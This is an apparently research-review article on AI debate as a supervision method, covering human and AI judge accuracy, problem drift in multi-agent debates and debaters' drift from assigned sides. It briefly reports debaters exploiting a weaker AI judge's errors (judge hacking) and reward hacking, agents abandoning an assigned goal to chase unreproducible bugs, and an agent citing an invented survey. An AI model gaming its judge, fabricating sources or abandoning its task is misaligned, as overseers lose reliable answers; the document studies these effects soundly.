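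The single adviser often persuaded judges, whether it was right or wrong. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them, and judges who started out right gave up their answer 51% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Combining the published figures gives a final accuracy of 84% for judges whose adviser defended the truth and 37% for those whose adviser defended the falsehood.

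It follows that a debate isn't always better than one adviser. If an adviser defends the truth a share *x* of the time, the judge's expected accuracy is

0.84*x* + 0.37(1 − *x*),

which passes the 70% that judges reached after a debate when *x* is about 0.7. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would bring these judges to about 79%, if they treated it as they treated the one in the study. Debate is better understood as protection against a bad adviser. It costs accuracy when the adviser is good, because the judge must also listen to someone arguing for the wrong answer.

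Debate also gave people a better sense of when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the judge's confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly better than constant 50% confidence, whereas the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

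### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and nuclear fusion. For each development, they took ten true statements from sources such as NASA and paired each with a false statement they wrote, similar in length and detail. No outside experts checked the statements.

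Each false statement also fits a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement is that the government only funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

Two instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. On supersonic flight, one debater pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other answered that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Each debater had to stay consistent with the broader belief behind its statement, so the one defending the false statement had to deny that such aircraft worked at all. That may have made its case easier to reject than a false claim about American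 policy alone.

The study's best-known result is that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports this alongside the total of 507 participants, but the figures come from one group of 92 people. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before going on to discuss it. The published percentages imply these numbers of people:

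| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Before a discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 157 | 190 | 58 | 25 |

Across all groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Reading a debate corrected 35% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong. The gain of 10 points is a better estimate than the headline gain of 16, because the first group's accuracy was unusually low at the start.

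The debate-only group started low for two reasons. The researchers balanced each group so that roughly half the people held the broad misconception, and they designed the false statements to appeal to those people, who therefore did worse than a coin toss in every group. But in the debate-only group they began at 20%, compared with 30% to 38% in the others. That difference looks like bad luck in a group of 45 people, and it gave the group more room to improve.

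As in the COVID-19 study, a single adviser that defended a randomly assigned side didn't help. Among 80 people, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate-only group's final accuracy was 9 points higher, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The evidence here that debate beats one adviser is therefore weaker than the evidence that debate helps at all.

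In the Argentine study, people who held the misconception gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though most still chose the false statement, while accuracy among those with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream and sceptical judges gained equally. But those two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, whereas the Argentine study sorted people by whether they were wrong about the subject.

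After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same subject, to see whether they had revised the broader belief. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as in the debate-only group. But the uncertainty range is 49% to 67%, so the result doesn't establish that what they learned carried over to the new statement.

Debate may help less with questions of opinion than with questions of fact. Shi and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They showed people debates between several AI personas about controversial issues. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the debates shifted beliefs no more than a conventional presentation of retrieved information did, but they offered some protection to people strongly prone to bias.

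Combining judges' separate answers helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three afterward and took each group's majority answer. Accuracy was 43.1% before the debates and 62.5% after, or 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the person's confidence. When people discussed the debate in a chat room, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, although they became more confident.

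### AI models as judges

If people judge better after a debate, developers might hope to replace these human judges with AI models, which are cheaper and faster. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for judges with no assigned beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
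| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who improve, with weaker models, which don't. But five of these six models still finished far ahead of the people because they already knew most of the answers. They had little to learn from debate, and any doubt the false side raised would mostly affect answers that were already right. Opposing-sides debate had the same problem in the second section, where it lowered the scores of a model that usually answered correctly by itself.

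The researchers also assigned beliefs to the judges in the system prompt so that they would have something to learn. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true general belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, so the debate slightly reinforced whichever belief it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt instructed the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that keeps its false belief may be following the first instruction rather than misjudging the debate.

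Rahman and colleagues had more success with personas for judges. They gave GPT-4o their study participants' age, education, politics and other details, along with their answers to questions about COVID-19. After a debate, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the participants. The debaters knew the judge's persona and could tailor their arguments to it. When they didn't know it, accuracy was 77.3%, so tailoring did no visible harm when both sides could do it.

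The judges with personas didn't closely resemble the people they were imitating, so their results are weak evidence that a judge reasons better as a particular person than as a generic assistant. After the same debates, they agreed with the human judges on 66.1% of decisions, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona, at 67.9%. Two judges with their levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Differences between the prompts may also have contributed to the results. For example, the persona prompts for the single-adviser format have stricter rules about which evidence counts as verified.

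The gain would also be surprising because personas mostly lowered debaters' accuracy in the experiments in the third section, although those debaters weren't judging. Still, one model and one set of claims aren't enough to recommend personas for judges, especially since an assigned false belief was so damaging in Carro and colleagues' study.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the AI part of their study with claims about climate change. A single adviser again raised accuracy when it was right and sharply lowered it when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. No people judged these claims. About 79% of the claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by calling them all true.

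Putting several AI judges together doesn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and reach a consensus, with two copies assigned beliefs on one side and one on the other. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without forced consensus, lone judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion among panels of seven judges drawn from five models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

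### Better judging without better answers

In both human studies, the instructions required one debater to defend a falsehood in every debate. The debaters' positions were therefore right exactly half the time, both before and after the debate, and only the judge's accuracy improved. Debaters can also improve without a judge, for example by correcting each other's arithmetic.

Researchers test whether debate helps a judge by comparing the judge's decisions with and without it. Someone who just wants the right answer should instead compare the judge's verdict with the answer the debater would have given if nobody had assigned it a side. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 picks the true statement unaided, but GPT-4o, a weaker model, picked it 86% of the time. People who read a debate picked it 59% of the time, so they would have been right much more often if they had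 accepted GPT-4o's answers.

The experiment is still useful despite that, because supervision is for cases where nobody knows whether to believe the model, and researchers can only measure a judge's accuracy on questions whose answers they already know. But a rise in human accuracy is no reason to use a debate when a trustworthy model is available.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used debate to answer legal questions, with no outside judge. It therefore doesn't test whether debate helps a judge, though law seems a natural place to do so because judges in court hear two sides before deciding. Three copies of a model with different expert personas decided whether a statement was correct under given articles of the Japanese Civil Code. They either negotiated until enough of them agreed, or held a fixed number of rounds of discussion and then voted. The table gives average accuracy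 over three years of test questions, 264 in all.

| Model | One answer | Vote of three, no debate | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Debate helped two of the models by 4 to 8 points, helped the best one little or not at all, and hurt the weakest. The vote without debate is a weak control because it used only three answers and a temperature of 0.1, at which a model's answers hardly vary. The study also had no debates without the expert personas, so it can't show that the personas caused the gains.

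Two of the successes that Nguyen and colleagues describe didn't need an exchange between the agents. In one, the question was whether someone could cancel an act by a person of restricted legal capacity. The article doesn't allow this, except when the person was acting as legal agent for someone else of restricted capacity. A single model missed the exception in three attempts. In the debate, the first agent to speak found it and the other two agreed. In the other success, the first speaker again had the full solution, which required combining two articles.

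In one of the failures, all three agents first answered correctly that someone holding land as security for a debt pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second round, one objected that the article didn't contain the words about the contract, and the others adopted its wrong answer. More generally, extra rounds lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, while extra agents raised it slightly.

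The votes might still be useful to a human lawyer. For mid-sized models, about a quarter of the votes were split. Unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time, and split votes were right 48% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending the split cases to a person. But independent answers can also disagree, so a lawyer may not need a debate to find the doubtful cases. And 70% is too low for a firm to leave the unanimous cases unchecked.

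### When better arguments mislead

Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters help the judge sounds paradoxical, since persuasive liars should be dangerous. A simple model shows when it should hold. Let *t* be the strength of the case for the truth, *f* the strength of the case for the falsehood, and *k* the debaters' skill, which is the same for both. Suppose that hearing the debate changes the judge's odds of choosing the truth as follows:

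odds after = odds before × e^(*k*(*t* − *f*)).

An undecided judge starts with odds of 1. If *t* − *f* is 0.4 and *k* is 1, the judge chooses the truth 60% of the time, and doubling the debaters' skill raises this to 69%. If the falsehood has the better case by the same margin, these figures become 40% and 31%. Skill amplifies whatever advantage is already there, so more persuasive debaters help the judge only if Irving, Christiano and Amodei's assumption about lies holds for that question and that judge.

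The truth seems to have had the advantage with the people in Carro and colleagues' study. Among those with the misconception in the debate-only group, the odds of choosing the truth rose from 0.25 before the debate to 0.8 after it, a factor of about 3.2. Most still chose the wrong answer because their odds had started so low. On the same debates, Gemma's odds fell from 2.6 to 0.9. Its final accuracy was close to chance, so it may have lost track of the arguments rather than found the lies more convincing.

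When a single adviser defends a falsehood, there is no counterpart to *t*, so greater skill can only do harm. This fits the COVID-19 study, where a wrong adviser that contradicted judges' right answers persuaded them to abandon half of those answers.

When developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning, the debaters may learn whatever sways a particular judge, whether or not it relates to the truth. Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Models can also earn a high score without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate produced less reward hacking than standard training on an AI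 model's feedback.

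## Does a long debate keep to the question it was given?

A long debate is more likely to make its answer worse by revising it too much than by changing the subject. In the main study of problem drift, Becker and colleagues made debaters continue for seven rounds. On all ten tasks, the answer got worse in more debates than it got better.

### Scoring the answer after every round

The study measures drift by scoring the group's answer after each round, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *s*ᵣ is the score after round *r*, then

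FOCUSᵣ = *s*ᵣ − *s*ᵣ₋₁.

A negative value means the answer got worse in that round. The values from round 2 to round *M* add up to *s*ₘ − *s*₁, because the scores in between cancel out. A debate has problem drift at round *M* if this sum is negative, and it has recovered if a later round brings the score back to its first-round level or higher.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 or 0. For summaries, paraphrases and translations, it is BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely a text matches a reference. A tenth task, IFEval, checks whether the answer follows explicit instructions.

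Becker and colleagues also tried to measure whether the debaters kept to the subject by comparing the wording of their messages with that of the task. On MMLU-Pro, this measure had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024). Similar wording is a crude test of relevance, but the result suggests that a debate can keep or lose the right answer whether or not it stays close to the question's vocabulary.

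Each debate had three agents. For every item, Llama-3.1-70B generated three expert personas to suit the task, such as a professional translator, a native English speaker and a native German speaker. In each round, every agent wrote one message that either accepted the current solution or proposed a better one. The agents then voted on the proposals. In a second version, they took turns editing a shared draft instead of voting. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B or the much smaller Qwen2-7B, and they could see only the previous round and the current solution.

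Two features of this design encourage needless changes. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two rounds, but they still had to continue to the seventh. The prompt also told every agent to "improve the current solution" each time, although it allowed them to accept that solution as it was.

### How often the answers got worse

The table covers eight of the ten tasks, run with Llama-3.1-70B and voting. The "recovered" column is a percentage of the debates that drifted, and the other columns are percentages of all debates.

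| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered | Better in round 7 than round 1 | Worse in round 7 than round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 69.5 |
| Translation | 76.3 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 74.6 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 20.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Filling in a blank (WinoGrande) | 14.9 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
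| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 6.6 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Across all the knowledge and reasoning tasks, 6.6% to 15.5% of debates drifted. Debates about ethical questions recovered most often, in 45.4% of cases.

The drift rates for the writing tasks exaggerate the problem, because even a small fall in the score counts as drift. If the agents reworded a summary in every round without making it better or worse on average, the first of the seven versions would have the lowest score in only one debate in seven. The other 86% of debates would show drift at some point. The last two columns are better evidence, since aimless rewording would improve as many answers as it worsened. Paraphrases and translations clearly got worse, but the imbalance is much smaller for summaries.

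In one example, agents translating a German sentence settle on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending." The native English speaker then suggests more formal wording, the native German speaker refines it, and a round later they have "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending." The score on BLEU, an older measure that counts runs of words shared with the reference translation, falls from 56.6 out of 100 to 0. Few readers would call the second translation worthless, but it shares no run of three words with the reference.

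On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the second round and by only 0.3 to 1.0 points in each later one. Reopening a settled question therefore lowered accuracy more than any single round of further discussion.

A small extra test with GPT-5-mini gave much worse results, with 58.9% of MMLU-Pro debates ending worse than they began. But it also implies that the group didn't stay right throughout any of the 355 debates, compared with 51.7% for the older Llama model. The paper doesn't explain this, and a scoring fault seems more likely than a real drop in performance that large.

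### A summary that improves and then gets worse

Here is an example of how this can happen, using an invented scenario and invented scores. Three agents have to summarize a news article in one sentence. The article reports that a council has voted 7–4 to close the town library on weekdays, which will save £200,000 a year.

| Round | Current summary | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Councillors have voted on the future of the town library. | 0.70 | |
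| 2 | The town library will close on weekdays to save £200,000 a year. | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| 3 | The town library will close on weekdays after a 7–4 council vote to save £200,000 a year. | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 4 | A 7–4 council vote will restrict access to the town library, saving £200,000 a year. | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| 5 | A divided council has backed savings that affect access to the town library. | 0.67 | −0.04 |

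The first summary leaves out what the council decided, a real fault that the second round fixes. After that, a political reporter wants the vote included, a policy analyst points out that the library isn't closing completely, and an editor finds the sentence too crowded. Each objection is reasonable, but by round 5 readers can no longer tell from the summary what will happen.

The changes add up to −0.03, so this debate has drifted by round 5. A debate can count as an improvement even if it went on too long. If this one had stopped at round 4, it would have counted as an improvement of 0.01, although it had already lost most of what it gained in round 2.

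### Why fixed answers limit drift

A multiple-choice question gives the debaters less to change. They can reword their reasons for choosing option B without affecting the score, which can change only if they choose a different option. Becker and colleagues also suggest that the listed options keep agents on track, and that problems with several reasoning steps leave less room for cosmetic edits.

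Part of the difference, though, comes from the scoring. An explanation can get vaguer for six rounds without affecting a multiple-choice score, whereas BERTScore changes with every edit to a summary. When a multiple-choice debate does drift, the answer changes from completely right to completely wrong.

The list of options only helps if the agents stick to it. In one debate, three biology experts had correctly agreed on option B, that one protein attaches to a stretch of DNA by binding together with another. The epigenomics researcher then objected that there was no direct evidence that the two proteins interact, and proposed an "Option B-variant" with a different mechanism. The variant won the vote but scored zero because it wasn't one of the options.

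### What goes wrong in the discussion

Eight annotators who work on language processing examined 170 excerpts from debates that had drifted. Each excerpt contained the round in which the answer got worse and the round before it. They could give an excerpt more than one label.

| Problem | What it includes | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | repetition, circular discussion | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback | too much criticism or too much agreement | 45 |
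| Lack of clarity | overanalysis, insignificant changes | 43 |
| Failure to do the task | going off topic, ignoring instructions | 35 |
| Knowledge gap | invented facts, unsupported assumptions | 28 |
| Logical error | faulty reasoning, lack of common sense | 28 |
| Low-quality engagement | ignoring the other agents' points | 25 |
| Linguistic error | ungrammatical or endlessly repeated text | 23 |

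The annotators found none of these problems in 29 excerpts. Going off topic is only part of one category, which applies to about a fifth of the excerpts.

Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score only drops if the answer changes. But Becker and colleagues found that repetition often occurs with poor feedback or trivial edits, and they suggest that agents with nothing new to add start making small changes. In one IFEval debate, the task was to repeat a question word for word and then name the actor who played Gandalf. The group did this correctly in the first round. In the second, a "pop culture enthusiast" added that the actor had played two versions of Gandalf, a "movie database manager" approved, and the new answer failed the instruction check.

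These labels describe debates that drifted but don't show what caused the drift. The annotators saw no debates that kept to the original question, and those may be just as repetitive. Only one person labelled each excerpt, so we can't tell how often two annotators would have agreed.

### When extra rounds help

An earlier study, *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024), introduced the term "problem drift". Its debates ended as soon as the agents agreed. Harder questions took longer to settle, so Becker compared the debates with a single model on the same questions. On StrategyQA questions where the debaters agreed in the first round, they got 62.2% right and the single model got 57.8%. Where they needed four or more rounds, they got 69.1% right and the single model got 44.6%. The debaters' advantage was therefore largest on the questions they discussed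 longest.

Other tasks showed the opposite pattern. On a set of ethical questions, the debates' accuracy fell from 93.5% when they ended in one round to 47.1% when they took at least four, while the single model's fell only from 82.9% to 76.5%. These figures come from a single run. The later seven-round study, which used different ethical questions, found no comparable drop, as 5.7% of answers improved and 8.2% got worse.

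The two studies' results on StrategyQA may differ because they used different stopping rules. In the 2024 study, the agents kept talking only while they disagreed. In the seven-round study, they continued after agreeing, and slightly more answers got worse than got better.

Other experiments also found that the best number of rounds depends on the task. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) used debate to turn word problems into equations for optimization software. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. Further rounds raised accuracy on a difficult industrial test from 71.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on an easier test fell from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second and third rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy mostly levelled off or fluctuated with more rounds, and on a mathematics test it fell slightly. Accuracy also fell in later rounds of the legal debates in *L-MAD*, which the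 paper attributes to agents criticizing valid reasoning too much.

Longer debates don't always drift. *The Value of Variance* (2026) tested a mixed group of five agents with 3, 5 and 10 rounds, and ordinary debate gained about 2 to 3 points for every five extra rounds, a small gain for the added computation.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for an early peak. In its model, useful criticism raises each agent's chance of being right, but the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from four rounds to eight would add about as much as going from one to two. Meanwhile, the agents read more of the same text and their answers grow more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful.

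### Detecting and repairing drift

A developer can't calculate FOCUS during a real debate because it requires the correct answer. Becker and colleagues therefore built DRIFTJudge, a detector that uses the debaters' own model to compare the solutions from two successive rounds and judge whether the new one is worse. On MMLU-Pro, it detected 57% of the rounds that drifted, but only 15% of the rounds it flagged had actually drifted.

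Most of the detector's alarms are false because drift is rare in any single round. The published rates imply that about 24 out of 1,000 rounds drift. The detector catches about 14 of them and raises about 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy is 91%, which is lower than the roughly 98% a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

After an alarm, the system can either discard the round and run it again or bring in a fourth agent, DRIFTPolicy, which reads the discussion and gives feedback based on the list of common problems. To test these repairs separately from the detector, the researchers first used the correct answers to trigger them. Out of 373 debates, an average of 49.0 drifted with no repair, 39.7 with the feedback agent (19% fewer) and 35.7 with a rerun (27% fewer). The paper's headline figure for the feedback agent is a 31% reduction, which doesn't match these averages.

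The next table shows what happened when the detector triggered the repairs. It gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro after the first and seventh rounds.

| Model and method | No repair | Feedback agent | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.3 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, shared draft | 59.7 → 57.5 | 60.8 → 56.7 | 61.2 → 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.9 → 39.2 | 40.2 → 39.4 | 42.3 → 38.1 |
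| Qwen2-7B, shared draft | 43.6 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 35.7 |

The feedback agent's best result was with Qwen and voting, where the loss was 0.8 points instead of 3.7. (The paper gives the smaller loss as 0.08, which doesn't match its accuracy figures.) But compared with debates with no repair, those debates started 2.7 points lower, before any repair could have taken place, and finished only 0.2 points higher. With a shared draft, both repairs increased Llama's losses.

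In all twelve cases, accuracy was lower after seven rounds than after one. Stopping after the first round would have given more accurate answers than any of the repairs, with much less computation. The first round already includes some exchange, because the second and third agents read what the agents before them wrote.

### A debate tournament that turned into bug reports

The AI Village is a project in which models from several developers each get a computer, share a group chat, and pursue goals set by the organizers. In the summer of 2025, their goal for one week was to form two teams and debate, with one agent as judge. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* describes ten completed debates on topics such as universal basic income and autonomous weapons. The agents forfeited many speeches because they misjudged the timing or were busy preparing on their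 computers.

On the third day Adam, who had set the goal, reminded the agents to debate. He added that most of the "bugs" they had reported were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. According to the account, by the last two days they had stopped debating and were testing supposed bugs, building bug trackers and writing reports to the administrators. They couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested.

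Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and the page carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The account overstates the evidence by presenting the 48% as proof that Adam was right, because a bug that nobody can reproduce may still be real, and the figure doesn't show what happened with the other 52%.

The organizers' review partly supports this. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky confirms that the agents chose their own topics, teams and winners, and names OpenAI's o3 as the winner. She doesn't mention the bug reports from that week, but she describes similar episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped when it was misclicking, and its claims about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. She also reports that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer, and she calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled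 experiment".

The agents abandoned the tournament, which is closer to goal drift than to problem drift. It doesn't fit Becker and colleagues' definition of problem drift because nobody scored the debates from round to round. Nothing in either account suggests that arguing caused the agents to leave. They had computers and memories of earlier faults, and the review describes them abandoning other goals in much the same way.

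### Whether personas make it worse

Becker and colleagues suspect that personas can make agents put their own preferences above the task's requirements. A persona can also make an invented fact seem credible. In one of their debates, the question was what share of Chinese pupils aged 13 to 15 had been in a physical fight at school. The group had the right answer, 19%, until a "global health researcher" cited a nonexistent 2015 survey report that gave 29%. A "World Health Organization data analyst" vouched for the report, and the group switched to 29% in the next round.

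The study included no debates without personas, so it can't show whether an agent without one would have invented the same report. Becker (2024) came closer to that comparison by replacing one of three experts with a neutral agent that drafted solutions but did not vote. Results got worse on ethical questions and StrategyQA but better on paraphrasing. Because the change removed a vote as well as a persona, these results don't isolate the persona's effect. He also compared final scores, not drift.

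The experts in both studies were also meant to complement each other, not to disagree. The AI Village teams took opposite sides, but their tournament had no comparison group. So neither the drift study nor the tournament shows whether agents with opposite personas drift more than agents with none. An opponent might find more to change in a good summary, or it might reject the pointless edits that agreeable experts accepted.

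## Do debaters keep the sides and characters assigned to them?

Debaters often don't keep their assigned sides or characters. When Ko and Geiping had models argue for and against a proposal for 20 turns, several drifted towards the middle, some reversed direction, and xAI's Grok 4.1 held its position. Each model also drifted into its own style, whether or not it had a side to defend. There is less evidence about assigned characters, most of it from older models, but debaters in those experiments lost their characters and sometimes took on someone else's.

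### Twenty turns for and against

The debates, published in June 2026, covered 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and tuition-free college. Each debater's system prompt contained instructions to contribute thoughtfully to an online forum, followed by a side to take. In the tuition debate, the supporter was to "intrinsically" believe that free college could reduce student debt and benefit society, while the opponent was to believe that it would cost taxpayers billions and attract students who might never finish. Both debaters then read the same neutral opening, and no judge picked a winner.

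After every turn, each debater rated six statements, such as "I support tuition-free public college", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When two different models debated, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side. Sometimes a GPT model in the opposer's role became more supportive as the debate went on. Grok kept an extreme stance to the end.

These side assignments are less strict than those in the affirmative-negative protocol. The prompt gives the debater a belief but doesn't require it to defend that belief against all objections, so a debater that softens its position after a good argument may be following the forum instruction. The same models might keep their positions longer under a stricter prompt.

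The ratings are also self-reports, which can differ from what a reader would see. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured simulated people at turns 6, 12 and 18 of a conversation, using both self-reports and an observer. For Claude with a default persona, the average self-report went from 18.4 to 19.4, while the observer's score, on a different scale, more than doubled from 2.07 to 4.48. Ko and Geiping got very similar results when they asked how correct each statement was instead of whether the debater agreed with it, but the debater answered both versions of the questionnaire itself.

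### The same conversation without sides

To see what effect assigning sides had, Ko and Geiping also had two copies of each model discuss the topics as neutral "discussants". The copies didn't settle at the midpoint of the scale. Grok stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 3. A model therefore leans one way even without an assigned side, and that leaning can work against the side it is assigned.

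This makes Grok's firmness a little less impressive, since a supporter that already leans towards support can easily keep its side. The better evidence is that Grok's supporters and opposers kept different stances even when their messages became similar. The paper doesn't test whether the models that softened were returning to their default view or compromising with the opponent.

The discussants also ended up writing in the same distinctive ways as the debaters. Each model's last messages formed a recognizable group whether or not it had a side, so opposition neither created these styles nor prevented them. Repeating some of the debates with different random seeds gave similar endings. Ko and Geiping call these end states *attractors*, borrowing a term for the states a changing system settles into.

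### How far one debater pulls another

If each model has its own end state, two styles compete when different models debate. Ko and Geiping compared these debates with debates between copies of one model to measure which model moved towards the other.

They turned every message into a list of 384 numbers, using a model that gives similar texts similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so that two messages wouldn't count as close just because both were about zoos. Let *s*_A be the point where model A ends when it debates a copy of itself, *s*_B the same for model B, and *m*_A the point where A ends after debating B on the same topic. The *partnerward pull* on A is

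pull = (*m*_A − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|².

The dot stands for the dot product, which here measures how much of A's movement was in B's direction. A pull of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means it covered the full distance.

Suppose each message were represented by only two numbers. A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), but after debating each other A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 4). The pull on A is 3 × 10 / 100 = 0.3, and the pull on B is 0.2. Both also moved sideways by 4, in a direction neither moves when debating a copy of itself. The distance between them shrank from 10 to 5, which Ko and Geiping would record as a *contraction* of 50%.

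The table gives the average pull on each model. The last column shows the average contraction over that model's debates with other models, calculated from the published results for each pair.

| Model | Pull towards partner | Other models it debated | Contraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 1 | 68.0 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 5 | 21.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 5 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 5 | 7.2 |
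| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 5 | 20.4 |

The gap between debaters contracted by an average of 23.6% over all 17 pairings, so they usually moved closer together but remained easy to tell apart. Claude Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano most, although nano's figure comes from debates with a single partner, GPT-4o mini. Influence also depended on the pairing. GPT-4o mini pulled nano more than nano pulled it (a difference of 0.364), but Haiku pulled GPT-4o mini more than GPT-4o mini pulled Haiku (a difference of 0.507).

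The pull scores probably overstate how much influence the partners had. Every conversation ends with some quirks of its own, and A's usual ending includes quirks that neither B nor a fresh conversation with A would share. A fresh conversation will therefore tend to land a little closer to B, even if B has no effect on it. If the quirks have size *q* and the lasting difference between the two models has size *d*, the expected pull from chance alone is about

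*q*² / (*d*² + 2*q*²),

which is one third when *q* equals *d*. Ko and Geiping calculated a chance level for the sideways movement, but they report none for the pull. Grok's results suggest that this matters, because Grok apparently moved about halfway towards its partners and yet the distance between them hardly shrank. Contraction doesn't have this built-in bias, so it is the safer figure.

Neither measure shows whether the debaters agree, because both compare how messages are written as well as what they claim.

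### Fewer rebuttals and more praise

Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the debates for agreement, flattery and other traits. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last. Rebuttals fell from 15.7% of the debaters' argumentative moves to 6.1%. By the end, most debates were no longer arguments, even though the prompts still assigned opposite beliefs.

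Two copies of the same model could agree almost from the start. Copies of Nemotron with opposite sides averaged 0.837 for agreement, while copies of Grok averaged 0.123. Grok also lowered its partners' agreement scores by 0.278 compared with their debates against copies of themselves, a larger effect than any other model had. Choosing a disagreeable model may therefore keep debaters opposed better than writing a more disagreeable prompt, though no experiment has compared the two.

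In two of the published debates, one debater picks up the other's style. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite began by arguing about a ban on cell phones in schools. Haiku kept asking whether they had really tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it, and Gemini praised this "critical metacognitive insight" and started analysing the conversation too. The question was a good one, but they were now discussing their own debate instead of cell phones.

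In the other example, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms. They thanked each other for thoughtful responses, then for the thanks, until they were mostly complimenting each other's commitment to education. Both sides of the debate disappeared from the text without either model needing to be persuaded of anything.

### When similar statements don't mean agreement

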